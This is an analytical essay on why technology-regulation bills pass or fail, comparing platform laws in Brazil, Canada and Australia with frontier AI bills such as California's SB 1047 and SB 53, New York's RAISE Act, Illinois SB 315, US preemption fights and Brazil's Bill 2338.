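Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is the amount of attention the public pays to an issue. When it is low, officials rely on companies' expertise and settle matters in committees or private meetings, and politicians have little to fear from voters who aren't following. Press coverage weakens companies' advantage by drawing public attention to the issue.

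Culpepper has since studied scandals, which raise salience suddenly. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviews him and his co-author Taeku Lee about research covering nearly 70,000 survey respondents. In their experiments, people who read a real news story about a corporate scandal became more supportive of regulation than people who had not. In Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*, Lee says that about 200 food-safety bills had died in the US Congress before the writer Upton Sinclair exposed conditions in the meat industry, and that a law followed within months.

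Brazil's child-protection bill fits this pattern well. It had been in Congress since 2022 and passed three weeks after Felca's video. Bill 2630 does not fit, because it had enormous public attention in the week it lost its majority, and Google paid for much of that attention. Australia's misinformation bill and KOSA were also well known, but neither became law.

Culpepper and Lee explain such cases by arguing that attention weakens business only when most people draw the same lesson. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, left-leaning American media blamed weak regulation, right-leaning media blamed its founder's morals, and the public divided in the same way. Bill 2630 looks similar, since Lula's supporters saw it as a law against lies and Bolsonaro's saw it as censorship. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because we may learn only afterwards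 whether an issue will divide people.

The theory should be more accurate about details that few voters follow. Google won its fixed payment in Canada in the regulations, after the main vote. In Brazil, an employee of the Digital Citizenship Institute drafted amendments for deputies out of public view in 2022. But Facebook got its best terms in Australia while its news ban was the biggest story in the country. Overall, the twelve bills support Culpepper's claim moderately on the wording of laws and weakly on whether they pass.

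### Do users protect the platforms?

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, observes that single companies, above all the technology giants, now often matter more than the business associations he had studied. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, had already proposed a separate explanation for these companies' power. They argue that people value large platforms and depend on them every day, so politicians hesitate to pass a law that might make the service worse. A platform doesn't need to threaten politicians, as a car maker can by threatening to close a factory, because they already expect its users to be angry.

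This alliance between company and user breaks down when their interests visibly conflict, as they did after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. It also breaks down when an issue makes people think as citizens instead of customers. In the United States, Uber presented itself as the alternative to overpriced taxis. Uber lost in Denmark, where trade unions focused the debate on unpaid taxes and the welfare state.

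Culpepper and Thelen made two predictions that have held up well. They expected platforms to take political fights to the public, which most large companies avoid. Google later did so on its Brazilian homepage. *Australia's News Media Bargaining Code and the global turn towards platform regulation* (Bossio, Flew and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Australia Google put warnings in its search engine and hired a comedian to present its case. Culpepper and Thelen also expected courts and competition authorities to be the greatest threat to platforms, because neither depends on voters. Australia's competition regulator later drafted the bargaining code, and Brazil's Supreme Court imposed the liability rules that Congress had abandoned.

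Users have helped the companies less than the theory suggests. Bossio and colleagues describe the Australian response to Google's campaign as "somewhat ambivalent", and Google soon began signing deals. Facebook's Australian news ban caused outrage, partly because it also cut people off from health and emergency pages. In Brazil most people favoured regulation, and the best-documented pressure on undecided deputies came through churches. Canadians kept using Facebook after news disappeared from it, so the block did Meta little harm, but they did not make the government repeal the law.

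The theory does help explain why age limits pass. Culpepper and Thelen point out that users can protect a platform only if they vote where it is regulated. Airbnb's customers in Barcelona are mostly tourists, so the city's politicians can regulate it without angering their own voters. Age limits likewise restrict users who are too young to vote, though they may be more attached to social media than anyone else.

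Politicians may also defer to platforms out of concern for their own campaigns. Natalia Viana of Agência Pública told Tate that politicians in Brazil need social media to get elected and are afraid of losing access to it. That could explain caution even where voters want regulation. But the deputies who passed the child-protection law in 2025 needed social media just as much.

### Six expectations

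The comparison suggests six expectations about future bills, some much better supported than others.

Companies avoid legal duties when the law leaves them an easy way out. The evidence for this is strong, although it comes from only two laws. Meta removed news in Canada, and both Google and Facebook stayed outside the Australian code. Avoidance can still give the government what it wanted, as in Australia, where companies stayed outside the code by paying publishers. A company will also leave only if leaving costs less than complying, which is why Google kept news in Canada.

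Bills whose votes are still in doubt late in a session are likely to fail, because unfinished bills die when the session ends and opponents need only delay them. The cases support this fairly strongly. C-63, its predecessor C-36 and the 2024 version of KOSA all ran out of time. Lateness did not stop Australia's age limit, which passed in eight days at the end of the parliamentary year, because the opposition wanted it too.

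Governments often delay or weaken laws after passing them. The evidence is strong for delay and moderate for weakening. Australian ministers never applied the bargaining code to anyone, and Canada's final regulations dropped the formula that would have set a minimum payment. Culpepper told Grossmann that he expects this after any scandal-driven reform, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law that Congress loosened for some banks in 2018. But Australia replaced its code with a levy that is harder to avoid, and California's voters approved a privacy law in 2020 that legislators may strengthen but not weaken. Some platform laws, including Australia's duty of care, are too new to judge.

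Moderate evidence suggests that narrow bills survive better than combined ones. The evidence is only moderate because the problem seems to be joining a popular measure to a disputed one, rather than breadth itself. C-63 is the clearest example of this problem. Britain's Online Safety Act is very broad, yet it passed after ministers removed its most disputed part. Combining measures can also attract support. Including payment for news in Bill 2630 won Globo's backing, but it also gave opponents another argument.

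Evidence is mixed on whether identifiable victims win votes for a bill. Felca's video and Molly Russell's death both helped get laws passed, but victims' cases have not been enough to pass KOSA or Bill 2630. In experiments by Lee and Culpepper, victims' stories and a plain account of what a company did had similar effects on public opinion, though Lee had expected the stories to have more. But these experiments surveyed the public, and a legislator who has met a dead child's parents may react differently.

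The claim that failed bills return narrower is the weakest of the six claims. Many do return, but not always in narrower form. C-36 came back inside the much larger C-63, and C-34 left out C-63's criminal law but added an age limit and rules on chatbots. Brazil's Bill 2630 has not returned, and the country's child-protection law began as a separate bill while 2630 was still pending. A government that has lost a bill has good reason to cut the provisions that caused trouble, but it may also add others that have become popular since.

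## Have frontier AI bills in the United States followed the same course?

Frontier AI bills have followed the same course only in part. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, and each mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and it returned in a narrower form a year later. SB 1047 had majorities in both chambers and did not restrict speech, so the two factors that best separated the platform bills that passed from those that failed would have predicted its success. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, largely because its members disagree about whether federal rules should displace state laws.

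### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters rather than everyday harms. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions if the modification cost more than $10 million. According to *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a critical study by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano from a Brussels trade think tank, no model met these tests at the time. Wiener was aiming at models that companies had yet to build, though some critics took the lack of covered models to mean that the bill would have no effect.

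The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety protocol and follow it;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm by an AI system acting largely on its own. The bill would have required companies that rent out computing power to check who was buying enough of it to train a covered model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports experts' view that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

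California's attorney general would have enforced the bill in court. Amendments in August 2024 mostly limited lawsuits for penalties to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent threat. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that only just qualified, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

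### Opponents, supporters and false claims

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said the federal government should set the rules on such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them in August, and then tentatively supported the bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

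Opposition from Newsom's own party may have hurt the bill more than opposition from the companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it, and eight other Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. That was a fair point in 2024, but it has since become weaker for cyberattacks. Others feared the bill would harm open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but they would still have had to judge, before releasing a model, whether other people could make it dangerous.

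Some of the claims about SB 1047 were false. Opponents in the venture capital industry warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee harms. An early version did require developers to certify certain facts to the state under penalty of perjury, but perjury covers only deliberate lies, and legislators removed the provision in August. Those who claimed the bill would burden ordinary start-ups ignored its $100 million threshold. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano write that the bill addressed only "humanity-ending disasters", although they also mention its $500 million threshold for damage. Most of these errors exaggerated a real provision, as did the claim in Brazil that Bill 2630 would ban Bible verses.

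### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

The first reason is hard to accept as the main one, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also leaves out cheap but dangerous models and does not distinguish between risky and harmless uses. The shutdown duty, the fines and the opposition of leading Democrats and technology companies are more plausible reasons for the veto, although only Newsom knows how much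 each mattered. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden any governor in more than 40 years.

SB 1047 is the clearest case so far in which industry opposition could have decided a bill's fate. After the California legislature passed it, opponents had to persuade only the governor, whereas Google's campaign in Brazil had to persuade dozens of deputies.

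### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study frontier AI. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency and also proposed independent testing of models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used much of this in SB 53. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who report risks. The law has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing risky models and no rules for companies that rent out computing power. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

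The number of models the law covers is unclear. CSIS found three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in public estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is almost certainly higher, since developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

CSIS observes that the state bills that became law mirror what companies already do. Most large developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53, so the law required little new of the more careful ones. But it strengthened their commitments by letting the attorney general enforce promises that companies could otherwise ignore. The companies' practices were also uneven. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute index cited by CSIS, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

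### New York's governor rewrites a bill

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As introduced, it required developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement before the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that passed was still stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

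Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislative leaders agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought most of the law into line with California's. They dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

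Developers didn't win everything. New York's RAISE Act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to oversee the law. The department can write more rules, including reporting requirements, so New York could tighten the law without another vote. California's law has no comparable regulator. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

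New York's law resembles Australia's bargaining code, which also passed after concessions to the companies, but Governor Hochul obtained New York's concessions after the legislature had voted. In both New York and California, a governor who disliked a strict bill ended up with a milder law, which took Hochul months and Newsom a year.

### Illinois keeps the audits

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature approved SB 315, which requires annual audits. Until then, it was reasonable to expect American states to pass only disclosure rules. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*, citing NBC News, gives the votes as 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

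According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. The auditor must be independent and understand frontier model safety. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that hires no auditor faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

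NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. If a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, an auditor could report that the company skipped the test, but would have no legal standard for deciding that the test was too easy. A cautious company with a demanding framework could even look worse in an audit than a careless one that promised little.

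SB 315 therefore disproves the strongest version of the view that only disclosure rules pass. It is consistent with a weaker version, that states will make companies keep their promises but won't decide what those promises should be. Illinois also shows that audit requirements can return after being cut, since California and New York removed them from their bills in 2025 and Illinois enacted them the following year. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but it isn't close to passing.

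The table compares the main terms of the bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test besides computing power | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
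| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

(Levi and colleagues list a training-cost test for New York as well as the revenue test, which seems to reflect the text before the amendments.)

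The fines have fallen furthest. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while each of the three laws in the table allows up to $1 million. Platform laws allow much larger fines than these three laws. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act allows fines of 5% of global revenue, which would be $25 million even for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

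### What the developers said about the later bills

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to federal testing or the EU's code of practice. After SB 53 was signed, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards a common standard, and Meta also called it a positive step. When Hochul signed RAISE, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support while asking for a federal law. A co-founder of Anthropic had earlier criticised the bill as too broad. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed SB 315, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unsettled auditing standards and harm to open-source developers.

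OpenAI opposed a bill with audits in 2024 and supported one, SB 315, in 2026. Large differences between the two bills probably explain much of the change. SB 315 has no release ban or shutdown duty, its fines are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and a rule shared by several states is easier to follow than a new one in each. A company may also support a mild law to prevent a harsher one, so OpenAI's endorsement doesn't show that it would have preferred a law to no law.

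### The contest over preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, matters more to the industry than any single state bill. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill. The Senate, which Republicans also controlled, removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted any compromise to protect state laws that shield children or prevent fraud.

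Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

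The states kept legislating. Hochul signed RAISE in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws after the order. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he criticised the administration's position for months and then won a seat in the state Senate. These politicians could reasonably doubt that the federal government would carry out its threats or that giving in would gain them much, as Australia's government could when it faced the threat of tariffs.

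The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't follow 50 different laws, is weak against the three frontier laws as they stand. A developer that meets the Illinois audit rule and the 72-hour deadline will satisfy most of what the other two laws require. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so large developers have good reason to apply the strictest version everywhere. The argument would be stronger if other states passed laws that conflicted with these.

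### Mythos and the voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Mythos, that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help. Until then, the Trump administration had treated AI safety rules mostly as an obstacle in the race with China. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying a possible order that would allow the general release of future models with security implications only "after they've been proven safe".

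The order Trump issued in June was much weaker. According to CSIS, it set up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the government access to models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

CSIS attributes the retreat to a deregulatory policy that had softened but was still in place. The order probably also stayed voluntary because most leading developers were already willing to share their models, so compulsion would have gained the government little at first. Another likely reason is that the president had no clear legal power to make companies get approval before releasing a model. Joe Biden's 2023 order had used a defence production law to make developers report large training runs, but that is a much lighter requirement than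 having to wait for permission.

The administration did use binding powers when it saw a threat from abroad. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The administration was willing to control who could use a dangerous model but not to decide whether a company could release one, so Mythos changed its view of what frontier models could do more than its view of regulation.

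### The federal bills

In early June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covered jobs, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

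Seven weeks later they introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no progress since.

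*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft under discussion in the Senate that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, a power the June order left out. The draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and preempted state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

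The combination can be seen as a bargain in which supporters of regulation get federal rules and companies get rid of the state ones. But each side must also accept the part it dislikes most, and supporters of strong rules must give up existing state laws for federal ones that might be weakened later. No federal frontier AI law had passed by early December 2026, when this Congress had about a month left.

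### What the election money bought

The fight over these laws moved into the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In April, it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

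The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go towards elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side.

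AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A widely reported total of $250 million also includes the cryptocurrency industry. The largest sum by far went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of RAISE, was running for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, or 42% of their spending on primaries. Rogelberg gets $27 million by including other groups that favour safety rules.

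Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future gained little from it. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same agenda. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, so it isn't clear that the AI money changed the result.

After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on one was $4.8 million, to support Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

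Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting a candidate who then lost the general election (White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Democrats won control of Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

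Election results don't fully measure the effect of this spending. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A senator who has seen $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might drop an amendment, and nobody would know. The signal seems to have been weak, at least in state politics, since the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously while the attacks on Bores were under way.

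Voters were not choosing between audits and disclosure either. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but data centres are large, nearby and hard to ignore. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance. Most politicians can still expect few voters to notice how they vote on a safety framework.

### Which expectations held

The expectation that failed bills return in narrower form was the weakest of the six drawn from platform regulation, but it has fit the AI bills best. SB 53 is SB 1047 without its most disputed duties. Preemption proposals in the House have also shrunk, from a ten-year moratorium to a three-year one and then to the narrower version in the FRONTIER Act. Illinois is the exception, because it restored a duty that two other states had dropped.

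Governments also weakened or delayed these laws, as expected. Hochul cut back RAISE before it took effect, and Illinois put off its audits until 2028. But New York's new regulator could strengthen RAISE, and it is too soon to know how any of the three states will enforce its law.

Combining a popular measure with a disputed one has caused as much trouble in Congress as it did in Canada. Legislators removed preemption from a budget bill and a defence bill, and both then passed. The Senate draft, which attached safety rules to preemption, fared worse and never became a bill. The FRONTIER Act resembles Canada's split of C-63 in that it is more focused and came with only months left in the session.

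Frontier AI bills did not need identifiable victims to pass. The three state laws concern disasters that have not happened, and no bereaved parents led the campaigns for them. The absence of victims may help to explain why the laws are mild, but both chambers also passed the stricter SB 1047, which had no victims behind it either. At the federal level, officials saw a concrete danger in Mythos before anyone had been hurt, and they responded with a voluntary order.

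It is not yet clear whether developers will avoid duties that leave them an easy way out. The obvious way would be to promise less in their frameworks. The Illinois law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If the change weakens the framework, the auditor will then check the company against the weaker version.

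## Have AI bills outside the United States followed the same course?

AI bills in Canada and Brazil had much the same trouble as those countries' platform bills, and Australia's government dropped its plans before writing a bill. The European Union and South Korea passed broad AI laws by large majorities, then delayed enforcing important parts of them. Brazil is the most surprising case because its bill stalled even after senators removed the provisions that opponents could most easily call censorship.

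### Canada's AI bill was stuck behind a privacy bill

Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two would have rewritten privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the minister if a system was likely to cause serious harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

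The bill did not define a high-impact system. Cabinet would have done that later by regulation, which the government expected to take about two years. MPs therefore had to consider heavy fines without knowing which companies might pay them. Critics also disliked the proposed enforcer, an official in Champagne's department, which was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The Act covered harm to individuals but not to groups, and it largely exempted the federal government's own use of AI.

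Committee hearings began in September 2023, 15 months after the bill's introduction. Champagne promised amendments at the first one. In October he listed seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts, and the full wording followed in late November. The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months after the bill appeared. They addressed the most serious criticism, but by then many witnesses had testified about a text the government was about to replace. One of the seven kinds was the software that search engines and social networks use to moderate and recommend content, so the amendments drew AIDA into the argument over online speech. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, still wanted Parliament to pass an imperfect law quickly.

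The committee began voting on the privacy provisions first, in April 2024. It stalled on the proposed tribunal and never reached AIDA. C-27 then died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as did C-63, the online harms bill.

The privacy provisions in Canada's Bill C-27 mainly delayed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which was part of the same bill, whereas the hate-speech offences in Bill C-63 lost that bill support. A separate AI bill could have finished its committee stage in 2024, but it would then have faced the same deadlock in the House of Commons.

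Canada has not replaced AIDA with another general AI law. It has had a voluntary code on generative AI since September 2023. Evan Solomon, whom Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would not bring AIDA back as it was. He put more emphasis on getting businesses to use AI. The chatbot duties in Bill C-34 are the closest thing to a successor, but they are much narrower.

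### Brazil's Senate passes a bill by cutting it

Brazil's Bill 2338 began with a commission of legal scholars and other experts that the Senate set up in 2022, according to *Brazil’s AI Act*, a comparison with the EU law by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the bill in 2023. It would ban systems of "excessive" risk, such as autonomous weapons, and require the makers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects and prevent discriminatory bias. Brazil's data protection authority would coordinate supervision.

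The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. An earlier attempt to get it through a Senate committee had failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), together with resistance from the right, as Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, reported. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, belongs to Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party. To win approval without a roll call, he gave ground on several points:

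- He accepted an amendment that took the recommendation algorithms of services such as YouTube and Instagram off the high-risk list.
- He removed some passages on "information integrity", roughly the aim that AI systems should support reliable and diverse information, but kept it as one of the bill's principles.
- The final text weakened protections for workers.

Opposition senators had feared that information integrity would lead to censorship. 1619 Education's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), a republished investigation by the Brazilian newsroom Núcleo, quotes Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders, who said the aim was to make systems more reliable, not to force platforms to moderate individual posts. But Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that followed the negotiations, said that even specialists did not agree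 on what "information integrity" meant. It is reasonable to worry about a vague legal duty concerning the accuracy of information, regardless of who raises the concern.

The senators kept the copyright chapter, which requires companies to pay the owners of protected work they use to develop commercial AI systems. Technology associations warned before the vote that this "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible". Several senators proposed amendments to let companies train on online content for free, but Pacheco rejected them all.

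### Two years in the Chamber

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 and went to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right party PP as rapporteur. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). It stopped meeting in November, according to a state news agency report relayed by the music news site Interspace Music. By mid-December the Chamber had postponed the bill into 2026.

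In early June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's Speaker, was still aiming for a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other measures were blocking the floor, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections.

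The Senate would have the final say on any changes the Chamber made. Its new president, Davi Alcolumbre, had fallen out with President Lula after the Senate rejected Lula's nominee for the Supreme Court. Bitencourt (2026) reports in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições* that Motta saw no point in hurrying while the quarrel lasted. Lula and Alcolumbre reconciled shortly before the elections, and a person close to the government told Bitencourt that the bill should start moving again.

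The bill has hardly moved since. On 6 November the newspaper O Globo called it ready for the floor, but Ribeiro was still describing what his text would contain and planning to meet Gomes to agree on wording. On 23 November the columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, described the bill as stalled. It was still waiting almost two months after the quarrel with Alcolumbre ended, so the quarrel can't have been the only obstacle.

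Deputies have until 22 December to vote this year. If they don't, the bill will probably remain pending. The Chamber usually shelves unfinished bills at the end of each four-year legislature, but its rules exempt those that come from the Senate. Bill 2630 remained pending after the 2022 election for the same reason. A bill can therefore stay undecided much longer in Brazil's Congress than in Canada.

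### Publishers return as allies

Payment for content is again one of the most contested parts of the bill. In July 2026 the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB was already discussing the possible removal of the whole copyright section, according to its *Indicação 76/2026* (2026). Samira de Castro, who heads the national journalists' federation, said technology companies were lobbying hard to have the section removed.

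Publishers have more reason to fight than they did in 2023, because chatbots and AI summaries can answer readers' questions without sending them to a news site. *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* (Conselho de Comunicação Social, 2026) made this argument at an August hearing, in a presentation to the council that advises Congress on the media. At the same hearing, Sérgio Branco, of a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, wanted companies to disclose their training data but warned against rules that would discourage Brazilians from developing models (*Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, Senado Notícias, 2026).

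Meta then strengthened the publishers' case by changing its commercial terms. From 20 November, media companies using its services would have to let it copy everything they published to train and run its AI. Associations representing newspapers, magazines and broadcasters sued. In early November a São Paulo court barred Meta from using their journalism without permission and ordered it to keep their accounts working, with a fine of 1 million reais a day, up to 100 million, if it disobeyed. GDA's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego*, which reprints the O Globo article, quotes party leaders who thought the ruling made legislation more urgent. O Globo belongs to the Globo group, which would gain from payments to publishers, so the newspaper may have overstated the momentum for legislation.

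Meta's leverage works differently in Brazil than in Canada, where the company removed news to avoid paying for it. In Brazil, Meta wanted the news, and publishers that refused its terms risked losing access to Facebook and Instagram.

The industry mainly warns that developers would train their models abroad, undermining both tax incentives for data centres and 23 billion reais of government investment in AI, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. The warning is plausible because training is easier to move than customers are, but it is a weaker argument against a law that also covers models trained elsewhere and sold in Brazil. Creators answer that without enforceable payment, companies will simply take the value of their work.

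### The same lobbyists, more quietly

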